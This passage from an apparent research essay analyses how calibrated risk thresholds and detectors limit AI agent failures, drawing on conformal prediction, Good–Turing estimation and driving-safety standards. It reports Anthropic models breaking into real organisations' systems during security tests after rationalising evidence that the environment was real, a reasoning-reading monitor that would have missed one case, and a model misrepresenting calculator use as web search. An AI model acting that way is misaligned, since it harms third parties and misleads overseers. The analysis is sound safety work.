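- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short abstract description, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they matter, and says whether this is risky. Every model passed more than 98% of these tests.
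- **Identification.** The model reads the full record of the same event, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. The average pass rate was 78.2%, and individual models ranged from 60.3% to 88.4%.
- **Execution.** The model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. The average pass rate was 13.3%.

The design of the tests exaggerates some of these numbers. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests without recognising anything. Tang and colleagues made the execution test hard by selecting situations in which agents had already gone wrong and requiring the highest safety score for a pass. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

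The drop from the first test to the second still suggests a way to build a detector, because only the description of the danger changed. Tang and colleagues had a model rewrite each proposed action and its circumstances as a short abstract description, and a second copy of the model then judged whether the action was risky. Across eight models, this raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14.0% to 69.3%. Telling the agent to be careful raised it to only 45.3%.

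### What misses do to a guarantee

Let H be the set of truly high-stakes cases and D the set of cases that the detector flags. The developer wants to limit failures in H but can apply a budget α only to D. Failures in H consist of those that the detector flagged and those that it missed:

P(F | H) = P(F and D | H) + P(F and not D | H).

The flagged failures in H are some of all the failures in D, so

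P(F and D | H) ≤ P(F and D) / P(H) ≤ α · P(D) / P(H).

The other term is the share of high-stakes cases that the detector misses, multiplied by the failure rate among them. Together these give

P(F | H) ≤ α · P(D)/P(H) + (1 − recall) · P(F | H, missed).

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are high-stakes, the budget is 1%, and the detector has the probe's recall of 43% and false-positive rate of 1%. The detector correctly flags 0.43% of all actions and wrongly flags 0.99%, so P(D) is 1.42%. The bound is then 1.42% plus 57% of the failure rate among the misses.

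The first part is above 1% because D is larger than H, and all of D's failures might fall on truly high-stakes cases. If failures were equally common among correctly and wrongly flagged cases, flagged cases would contribute at most 0.43%. The second part is usually the bigger problem, as the next table shows. The table also includes auto mode's error rates for comparison, although Anthropic measured these on actions that its classifier should block, which are not quite the same as high-stakes actions.

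| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Bound if 10% of misses fail | Bound if 50% fail | Bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 43% | 1% | 7.1% | 29.9% | 58.4% |
| Best monitor | 55% | 1% | 6.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 18.2% |
| Auto mode, first stage | 93.4% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 12.6% | 15.9% |

A separate 1% failure budget for all unflagged actions would not limit the failure rate among the missed high-stakes cases. These make up only 0.57% of all actions, so every one of them could fail without exceeding the budget. To add no more than about 1% to the bound, the budget for unflagged actions would have to be 0.01%, which would require the general caution that naming a high-stakes region was meant to avoid.

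There is also reason to expect more failures among the cases the detector misses than among other cases. The detector and the model that supplies the risk score often work from the same text, so wording that causes one to miss the danger may cause the other to miss it too. If the detector treats "responsible money laundering" as harmless, the model may also give it a low risk score, and the agent then acts without asking.

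The developer can instead limit the misses directly. They collect known high-stakes cases, assign a loss of 1 to each one the detector misses, and use the calibration rule to choose the detector's cutoff. A 5% budget for misses requires at least 19 such cases, and the second part of the bound is then at most 5% for future cases that resemble them. However, this enlarges the flagged region. If the detector has to flag 30% of harmless actions to reach 95% recall, D makes up almost 31% of all actions. To keep the first part of the bound near 1%, the developer then needs a budget of about 0.03% for D, which requires more than 3,000 calibration cases in D.

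A second detector that uses more compute can shrink D again by clearing false alarms, but auto mode's results show that this second detector may also clear some real dangers. The developer therefore has to measure recall for the whole chain of detectors. Multiplying the recall of each stage would be correct only if the stages' errors were independent.

### When the input does not reveal the stakes

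Some misses are unavoidable, because a high-stakes case and a low-stakes case can look exactly alike. For any detector,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the inputs of high-stakes cases and those of low-stakes cases. This follows from the definition of that distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. If TV is 0.5, no detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch more than 51% of high-stakes cases. If it is 0, flagging cases at random works just as well.

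Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what at first looked like a case of this kind. In July 2026, the company disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, and neither company knew this at the time.

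In its first account, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. A realistic target would not have disproved this belief, because designers try to make such tests realistic.

Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models had considerable evidence that they were using the real internet, but interpreted it in ways that allowed them to continue. How much could be inferred from the evidence varied from case to case.

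| Model | Evidence available to the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but nothing showed whether it had agreed to the test | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clear signs of the real internet, which contradicted the prompt | Noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, decided it was simulated and continued |
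| Internal research model | Mostly signs of the real internet, and later a sign that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise | First concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Anthropic tested these explanations by rerunning the models from points in the original records. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so the missing information about permission seems to have mattered. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may originally have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

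Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely than the original to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. So at least some of the evidence was recognisable, and the long record around it made it harder to recognise. Tang and colleagues similarly found that models judged risks better from a short description than from a full record.

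A detector that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records, one that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Auto mode's classifiers, which don't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. The security classifiers shipped with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three.

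A rule that blocks attacks on any system doesn't require judging whether the target is real. But Anthropic had left such safeguards off, as is usual in these tests, to measure how well the models could attack.

Some of the consequences were hidden. Software that Mythos 5 released during its test ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that the model did not know existed. A detector could not have identified that company in advance and could only have flagged the release, on the basis that published software can reach unknown people.

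Calibrating on earlier tests would not have helped, because breaking into the target harms nobody in a properly isolated environment. The correct label there is "harmless", so the calibration rule lets the agent proceed. With a live connection, the same action can do real damage. Separate budgets do not cover this kind of change because it happens inside a region.

A developer can sometimes make hidden stakes visible by giving the safeguard another observation. Before each test, a program outside the agent could have tried to reach the internet from the test machine and reported the result, so the safeguard would not have had to rely on the prompt. Anthropic lists careful checks of all internet connections among the measures that would have exposed the problem sooner. But someone has to think of running such a check, and both companies believed the machines were offline.

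## Can the regions be discovered from data?

A hand-written list of regions covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, but the agent's logs may reveal others. For example, if the agent often pays the wrong account when the invoice is a scanned image, its logs contain those failures whether or not anyone expected them.

Researchers have developed two kinds of methods for finding such patterns. One kind divides inputs into regions so that each region can have its own threshold. The other, slice discovery, finds groups of errors with something in common, so that a person can describe them and correct the model.

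### Cells learned from unlabelled inputs

Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organized Conformal Prediction*, learn regions without using any labels. Their method is for prediction sets but also suits an agent, as do the three other calibration methods below. It represents each input as a list of numbers and has four steps:

1. Before calibration, train a self-organising map on past inputs. The map is a grid of cells, each with a prototype, which is a list of numbers that stands for a typical input. Neighbouring cells have similar prototypes.
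2. Assign each calibration case to the cell with the nearest prototype.
3. When a new input arrives, find its cell in the same way. Collect the calibration cases from that cell, or from that cell and its neighbours.
4. Set the threshold from the collected cases.

Calibrating one cell at a time is Mondrian calibration with learned regions. Training fixes the cells before anyone looks at the calibration cases, so the guarantee is exact in every cell. But a finely divided map leaves many cells with too few calibration cases, and the agent has to defer in those cells.

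Pooling neighbouring cells provides more cases. The guarantee is still exact for a fixed group of cells taken together, but it becomes weaker for the cell in the middle, whose failure rate may be higher than its neighbours'. The permitted failure rate there rises from α to α + ε, where

ε = w₁d₁ + … + w_J d_J.

Here wⱼ is the share of the pooled inputs that fall in cell j, and dⱼ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between that cell's scores and the middle cell's. For an agent, this distance is the largest difference between the two cells' failure rates at any common threshold. Suppose the middle cell makes up a fifth of the pool and is at a distance of 0.05 from each of the other cells. Then ε is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 percentage points, and a 1% budget guarantees only that the middle cell's failure rate is at most 5%. A developer doesn't know these distances, and Berthier and colleagues leave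 to future work how reliably they can be estimated.

They tested the method on ten datasets, ranging from house prices to photographs, with a target coverage of 90%. Their main measure was the regional coverage gap, the average difference between a group's actual coverage and the target. To avoid judging the method on its own cells, they measured the gap in 25 groups from a separate clustering of the inputs. Compared with a single threshold, the method reduced the gap by an average of 14.8%, but its outputs were 3.0% larger.

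The gap fell on all ten datasets, but only five of the reductions were statistically significant. On the eight larger datasets, it fell by 0.35 to 1.44 percentage points. The two smallest had 154 and 58 calibration cases, so the method had to pool more of the map, and the gap fell by 2.7% and 1.1%. The main experiments all used pooled cells, so the exact guarantee for single cells doesn't apply to these results.

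The measure also penalizes too much coverage as heavily as too little. In one run on forest data, coverage rose from 83.6% to 91.4% in one cell and fell from 94.3% to 89.8% in another, and both changes reduced the gap. For an agent, only the first change would prevent failures, while the second would reduce unnecessary deferrals.

### Regions that follow the errors

Inputs that look alike may still need different thresholds, so three other methods use labelled outcomes to learn where thresholds should differ. Their guarantees are weaker than the one for a single cell, or depend on further assumptions.

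| Method | Data used to learn the regions | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organising map (2026) | Unlabelled inputs, separate from calibration | Full guarantee in each cell, reduced by ε if cells are pooled |
| Learned features (2024) | The calibration cases | A limit on the squared coverage error, averaged over all inputs |
| Representation-based groups (2026) | The calibration cases | Full guarantee in the selected groups, under an assumption about the search |
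| Stochastic grouping (2026) | Labelled cases, separate from calibration | Full marginal guarantee, reduced in each group by an amount that depends on the group |

*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) alternates between finding the best threshold for each of m regions and, with those thresholds fixed, training a model to assign each input to the region whose threshold suits it best. In the paper's introductory example, outcomes are noisier for positive inputs than for negative ones, so the method should learn to split the inputs at zero.

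They measure the squared difference between actual and target coverage at each input, averaged over all inputs. With n calibration cases, this average is, with high probability, of the order

√((m log n + C)/n) + 1/√m,

where C measures the complexity of the model that assigns the regions. An average can again hide a small region. If an agent with a 1% budget fails every time in 1% of its inputs, this adds only about 0.01 to the average. Even if the unspecified constants were 1, the bound could not exclude such a region without more than 10,000 learned regions and about two billion calibration cases.

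Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, search directly for the groups with the worst coverage. A neural network gives each calibration case a probability of belonging to such a group, subject to a minimum group size. The method draws several groups from these probabilities, calibrates on each, and combines the resulting prediction sets with the ordinary prediction set. An agent using the same approach would defer whenever any of these calibrations required it.

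The network can find groups that no single feature reveals. In one test on artificial medical data, the difficult cases were people labelled either "red" and female or "blue" and male. Half of all women and half of all men were difficult cases, so neither sex nor colour alone was informative. The new method reached the 90% coverage target in this group at every sample size. On census data, where the researchers had made incomes harder to predict for young men and older women, coverage was 89.8%, compared with 83.9% for an earlier method by Zhou and Sesia. But the new method's prediction sets excluded very little, containing on average 3.31 of the four possible income brackets.

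Xu and colleagues state a theorem that guarantees full coverage in the selected groups. The only assumption listed in the theorem is exchangeability, but the proof also assumes, following Zhou and Sesia, that the search finds the group an ideal search would have chosen. Xu and colleagues argue that their network is flexible enough to represent that group, but that doesn't ensure that training on a limited number of cases will find it.

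*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) learns several typical distributions of scores and gives each input its own mixture of them, rather than assigning it to a single region. The method then converts the input's score to a percentile of that mixture and compares the percentile with one common threshold. The guarantee is marginal. Within a group G, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distribution of percentiles in the group and that in the whole population. Δ would be zero in every group if the learned mixtures were perfect, but a developer can't assume that they are.

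The method reduced the average coverage gap from 27.1 to 0.8 percentage points on hospital records, and from 20.4 to 11.8 on nursery school applications. The 11.8-point gap is still serious. The target was 90% and coverage can't exceed 100%, so at least one group's coverage must sometimes have been below 79%. Xu and colleagues' method had a gap of 13.3 points in the same test, although it had reached its target on their own version of the nursery data.

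### Searching for errors with something in common

Slice discovery starts with a model's mistakes. A slice is a set of cases that share some characteristic, such as chest X-rays without a drain. Drains are part of the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, and then miss untreated patients.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) looks for such slices in three steps. First, an embedding model converts each input to a list of numbers. The model was trained on pairs of inputs and texts, so an image and a fitting description get similar numbers. Domino then groups cases with similar embeddings, true labels and predictions, using a setting that determines how much the labels and predictions count. Finally, it subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the slice's average embedding and picks the phrase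 that best matches the difference.

The researchers built 1,235 test settings, each with at least one known slice on which a real or simulated model did badly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the top phrase Domino gave to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on why the model failed there. The researchers scored only the closest match among the slices Domino returned, so returning others that corresponded to no real weakness didn't lower its score.

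A Domino slice can't serve directly as a region for calibration, because membership depends on the true label, which nobody knows when the agent has to decide. Somebody must first work out what the cases in the slice have in common and write a membership rule that depends only on the input.

### Can people describe where a model fails?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computing students. They ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 20 photographs from each of 12 slices and described where the model seemed to fail. For comparison, some of the slices were random collections of the model's errors.

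The researchers then found new photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs. This left out descriptions of rare situations, which are the hardest to check in practice too.

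A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of discovered slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. For example, a slice might contain 20 snowy street scenes in which the model missed a stop sign, even though the model handles most snowy scenes well.

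The three students who saw the same slice agreed on its meaning in only 25% of cases, such as "broccoli on pizza". In 30% of cases, each gave a different description. A developer who turned such descriptions into regions could therefore get quite different lists depending on whom they asked.

The 2026 methods avoid this problem by producing a rule that software can apply without a description. A self-organising map can assign an input to a cell even if nobody can say what the cell contains. This helps with calibration, but a developer who can't interpret a region also can't judge how much harm a mistake there would do. Xu and colleagues try to identify the features behind a group by making small changes to the network's internal representation. In their main test, they selected the two most affected features because they already knew that two were relevant. That test did not check whether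 people could correctly describe a group without that knowledge.

### Choosing regions after seeing the calibration data

When a developer searches many candidate regions, some will have unusual results by chance. Suppose an agent's proposed actions are harmful 3% of the time in every region, and the developer examines 200 regions with 100 calibration cases each. The chance that a region's 100 cases include no harmful actions is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, so about ten of the 200 regions will look perfectly safe.

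If the developer selects one of these and calibrates on the same 100 cases with a 1% budget, the agent may execute everything in that region, and 3% of its future actions there will be harmful. For a region named in advance, the guarantee allows for the 4.8% chance of a misleading sample because it averages over all possible calibration sets, but choosing the region with the fewest observed harms out of 200 makes a misleading sample almost certain.

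If the search selects the regions that look worst, the threshold inside them will tend to be too cautious. The remaining cases will look safer than they are, because the search has removed some of their failures. Xu and colleagues' combined sets avoid this second error because they always include everything in the ordinary prediction set.

The simplest repair is to use separate data. The developer searches for regions in one set of cases, settles on them, and calibrates on another set. Berthier and colleagues do this and need labels only for calibration, because they train the map on unlabelled inputs, which are plentiful in an agent's logs. Searching for errors requires labels for both sets. If the developer dislikes the calibrated result and redraws the regions, they need a new calibration set, because the old one has become part of the search.

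The alternative is to keep the same data and correct for the number of regions the search could have chosen. Under the stricter certificate described earlier, a single region with a 1% budget needs 299 cases without a failure. If the developer divides the permitted chance of error among all the candidates, the selected region needs 986 such cases with 1,000 candidates and 1,673 with a million. The requirement grows slowly, but the developer must fix the list of candidates before seeing the outcomes.

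A neural network has no such list, because small changes to its weights produce endless different groups. Xu and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), measured and true coverage differ in every possible group by no more than

c · √((V log N + t)/(δN)),

where V is the VC dimension of the network, N the number of cases, δ the group's share of them and c an unspecified constant. Their network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, with 2,048 connections between these layers alone. If V were 2,048 and c were 1, the bound for a group with 30% of 2,000 cases would be about 5, or 500 percentage points, which excludes nothing. Even with a V of 2, it would be about 17 points at 95% confidence. For a budget as small as 1%, separate data is therefore the more practical repair.

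### Frequent errors and costly errors

None of these methods accounts for how much harm an error does. The self-organising map groups similar inputs, the other calibration methods search for differences in scores or coverage, and slice discovery searches for concentrations of errors. If payments to new recipients and file renames needed the same threshold, Kiyani and colleagues' method could group them together, and the developer could not then give payments a tighter budget.

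Suppose an agent's log contains 10,000 labelled actions, and the developer estimates the harm of one failure of each kind in arbitrary units.

| Kind of action | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Harm of one failure | Average harm per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Messages | 3,900 | 78 | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Payments to new recipients | 100 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
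| Giving outsiders access to company files | 0 | 0 | Unknown | 10,000 | Unknown |

A search for frequent errors returns the calendar entries and ranks payments last. Severity labels solve this part of the problem. When the developer uses them to weight each failure by its harm, payments come first, with 100 times the average harm of messages.

But the result depends on a single failed payment. If payments fail 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 payments fails, in which case payments would seem harmless even with the weights. The developer can prevent this by labelling every case with the harm that a mistake would do, whether or not one occurred. The search then finds payments even if none failed. Somebody still has to decide that a misdirected payment is worse than a wrong calendar entry, which is the same judgement needed to write a list by hand.

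A search for frequent errors is more useful inside a region already on the list. Every mistake in a payment to a new recipient is potentially costly, so it matters if most of them involve scanned invoices. The developer could make payments with scanned invoices a separate region with its own threshold, although they would need far more than 100 payments to find the pattern and calibrate the threshold.

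### Regions missing from the data

Severity labels don't help with the last row of the table, which is there only because somebody thought of it. The developer can rate the harm of giving outsiders access at 10,000 or at ten million, but the log contains no case to label.

Some regions are missing from the data by chance. If one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is of a certain kind, a log of 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. A larger log would probably include some, but a few examples may not be enough to form a region. Berthier and colleagues' map for house prices has 56 cells, so the average cell contains almost 2% of the inputs. In a similar map of actions, a much rarer kind would usually share a cell with more common ones. Domino was tested on rare slices that made up between 1% and 10% of their class. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who built Domino, warn that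 such tools could give developers a false sense of security about slices the tools fail to find.

Other regions are missing from the data because those situations could not have occurred when the developer collected it. For example, the agent may since have gained a tool for sharing files. More data collected without that tool would not reveal the new danger.

A learned map doesn't necessarily make the agent cautious about such an action, because every input has a nearest prototype, however far away. A request to share company files may end up in the same cell as calendar invitations, because both screens show a list of names and a "Share" button. The agent would then apply a threshold calibrated on invitations. If the developer had named file sharing as a region, that region would have had no calibration cases, so the agent would have deferred every time.

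## What can be said about dangers that nobody listed?

A developer can write a careful list, search the logs for more regions and still leave out a high-stakes situation. How much protection remains there depends on how the situation relates to the calibration data. Suppose nobody made a region for requests to share company files with outsiders. There are three possibilities:

- The danger is *overlooked*. The calibration data contain such requests, but no region singles them out.
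- The danger is *unsampled*. Such requests could have turned up in the calibration data but happened not to.
- The danger is *new*. Such requests become possible only after calibration, for example because the agent gains a file-sharing tool or a partner firm starts asking for files.

The marginal guarantee covers a danger that nobody listed, but it only limits the average failure rate across all actions. If file-sharing requests make up 0.3% of all actions, a 1% limit can be met even when every one of those requests fails. A separate limit for "everything else" has the same weakness, because it is also an average.

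The marginal guarantee also covers a danger missing from the calibration set, because it averages over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and some of those contain the danger. A kind of action that is likely to be missing from a large sample must also be rare. If it makes up one in 10,000 actions, it adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if the agent gets it wrong every time.

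No guarantee covers a new danger, because the calibration cases are no longer exchangeable with future ones. The budgets for named regions still hold if the cases inside those regions have not changed, but they don't apply to file sharing. The developer can't tell from the log whether a danger is new or already existed but was never sampled, since the log contains no cases of it either way.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

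The developer can estimate how much of the agent's work is unsampled. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among N cases, the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind is about

f₁ / N.

Suppose a developer sorts 20,000 logged actions into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occur only once. The estimated share of future actions that will be of unseen kinds is 40/20,000, or 0.2%. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would take about 20 actions of unseen kinds in the next month.

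This works because a logged action can stand in for the next one. If we set one logged action aside, its kind is missing from the other 19,999 exactly when that kind occurs once in the whole log, which is true of 40 of the 20,000 actions. If a future action is exchangeable with the logged ones, it has almost the same chance of being of an unseen kind. If kind j has probability pⱼ and the cases are independent, the expected value of f₁/N is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^(N−1) over all kinds. The expected unseen share is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)^N, which differs only by one more factor of (1 − pⱼ) in each term.

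*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/N and 0.618/N. With 20,000 cases, that is a typical error of about 0.56 percentage points, almost three times the estimate. Errors this large occur only when kinds seen once make up a large part of the log. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. With 40 kinds seen once and 30 seen twice, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points.

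The developer needs a rule for deciding when two actions are of the same kind, but doesn't need to know what the missing kinds are. If every distinct screen is its own kind, almost every action occurs once and the estimate approaches 100%. If everything done with a file tool is one kind, then once the agent has renamed a file, the first request to share a file with an outsider counts as familiar. Dependence between cases can also distort the count. If one user triggers a rare kind of action five times in an afternoon, that kind no longer counts as seen once, even though no other user has triggered it.

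The 0.2% is also a total, which could consist of 20 kinds that each make up 0.01% of actions, or 2,000 kinds that each make up 0.0001%. Most of these kinds may be harmless, so the unseen share of all actions is only an upper bound on the share that is both unseen and dangerous. *NOVA* (2026), which studies discovery by AI, makes a similar point about systems whose outputs may be invalid. Good–Turing estimates the unseen share of all outputs, which is only an upper bound on the unseen share of valid ones.

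Calibration with a 1% budget needs 99 cases of a kind, so a kind seen five times is little better than one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to such kinds by setting a minimum number of cases that each must have. Setting one case aside, as before, gives an estimate of the chance that the next action is of a kind with fewer than 99 recorded cases. That chance is about the share of logged actions whose kind occurs at most 99 times in the log. If 3,000 of the 20,000 actions belong to such kinds, the chance is about 15%, far more than the 0.2% for kinds never seen.

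### The rule of three

A developer may also want an upper bound on the rate of a failure that has never happened. By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The rule approximates the calculation behind the minimum of 299 cases in Rahman and colleagues' stricter certificate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

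After 20,000 actions without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.015%, or about one failure in 6,700 actions. Showing that failures happen less than once in 10 million actions would take 30 million actions without a failure.

Somebody also has to notice the failures, which is difficult if nobody has described that kind of failure before. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which looked for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They sampled about 700,000 responses from two weeks of ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds.

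For an overall error probability of 5%, each of the ten kinds may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. To meet this condition, a kind must be common enough that about 20 appearances are expected, and 20 in 700,000 is about 0.003%. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, so under these assumptions none occurred at or above that rate. If the researchers had assumed at most one new kind, and that a single appearance was enough to find it, their formula would have become the rule of three, with a limit of 0.0004%.

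The evidence that the audit works is limited. When Williams and colleagues applied it to an earlier model, GPT-5.1, it detected "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. But this was only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and they already knew about it. A kind of misbehaviour just under the 0.003% limit would also still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million responses.

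### Severity and change

Good–Turing counts kinds of action and the rule of three counts failures, so neither accounts for how much harm a failure does. If one of the 40 kinds seen once were a catastrophe instead of an odd calendar entry, the estimate would still be 0.2%.

The earlier table of harms gave a value of 10,000 to a failure that lets outsiders into company files. If 20,000 actions without a failure imply that such failures occur in at most 0.015% of actions, their average harm is at most 1.5 per action, which is 15 times the average harm of messages in that table. If the right value is ten million, the maximum rises to 1,500 per action, and the data can't show which value is right.

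Both estimates also assume that future actions come from the same source as past ones. Suppose the agent gains its file-sharing tool the day after the developer calculates the 0.2%, and 5% of its actions then share files. At least 5% of its actions are now of a kind absent from the log, but the estimate from the log is still 0.2%. Similarly, 20,000 failure-free actions without the tool are no evidence that the agent uses the tool safely.

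### Unknown scenarios in the driving standard

Makers of automated vehicles have a standard that explicitly deals with unlisted dangers, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For instance, a camera may work as intended and the car may still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Example causes in the standard are failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, lack of robustness to variations in the input, and unexpected decisions. ISO considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

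The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. When a hazardous scenario is known, engineers change the system, restrict its use (for example, through the operational design domain), or have it hand control to the driver. They use further testing to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which ISO called "Area 3" in a draft, and each one they find becomes a known scenario.

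Since the search can't find everything, the standard also requires evaluating the residual risk from scenarios that remain unknown. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an industry standards body, describes the basis for approval as proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unknown, unsafe ones is "sufficiently low". The standard's 2022 edition added a clause on observing vehicles after release.

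It is hard to show that this likelihood is low. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) proposes strengthening the standard with numerical methods, because scenarios that are likely to be hazardous are still hard to find and quantify. It argues that existing traffic, crash and weather data must be examined in a completely new way before they can provide the likelihoods.

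It also points out that the conditions that trigger a hazard may depend on each other. Suppose a car has trouble when low sun and worn lane markings occur together, and each occurs on 1% of trips. If they are independent, both occur on 0.01% of trips. If the worn markings are on a road that commuters drive towards the sunrise, the figure could be as high as 1%, a hundred times as much.

Road testing alone is a slow way to show that unknown scenarios rarely cause serious accidents. By the rule of three, showing that they cause less than one per 100 million kilometres would take about 300 million kilometres without such an accident. If the manufacturer changes the software during testing, the kilometres driven before the change become weaker evidence.

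The ISO standard has a further gap when applied to AI agents. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so an equivalent standard for agents would not cover instructions that an attacker hides in an invoice.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates from samples too small to contain the failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, rely on the fact that a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A query that the model refuses today may get a harmful response once in a million attempts. Their method has four steps:

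1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of a harmful response.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts roughly such a line for many distributions.
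4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the score of the worst query among n future ones.

They tested the method on model-written queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high.

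Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of responses to every query takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a method that needs fewer samples. They alter the model's activations so that it responds harmfully more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

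Their results also show that a single response can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each of 313 harmful queries once with its most likely words, 1.6% of its responses were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each query, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the queries.

Small changes of wording mattered too. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated probability of a harmful response of about one in a million for a query on the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for a rewording with the same meaning. A developer who assumed that similar inputs carry similar risk would have been wrong by a factor of about 200,000.

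Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. But each original query had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so almost every query in the 70% had other rewordings of the same original in the 30%. Predicting risk for these queries is easier than predicting it for a new topic.

Williams and colleagues tested a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They had the model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations and used its rate of misbehaviour there as the forecast. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 categories and three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses,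 when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better in categories where the rate changed substantially.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a response exceeds a given level of severity. Its method, RareTrap, works through a series of rising levels. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second and 10% of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third is 0.1%. RareTrap generates new prompts near the ones that reached each level, so it needs as few as 200 evaluations.

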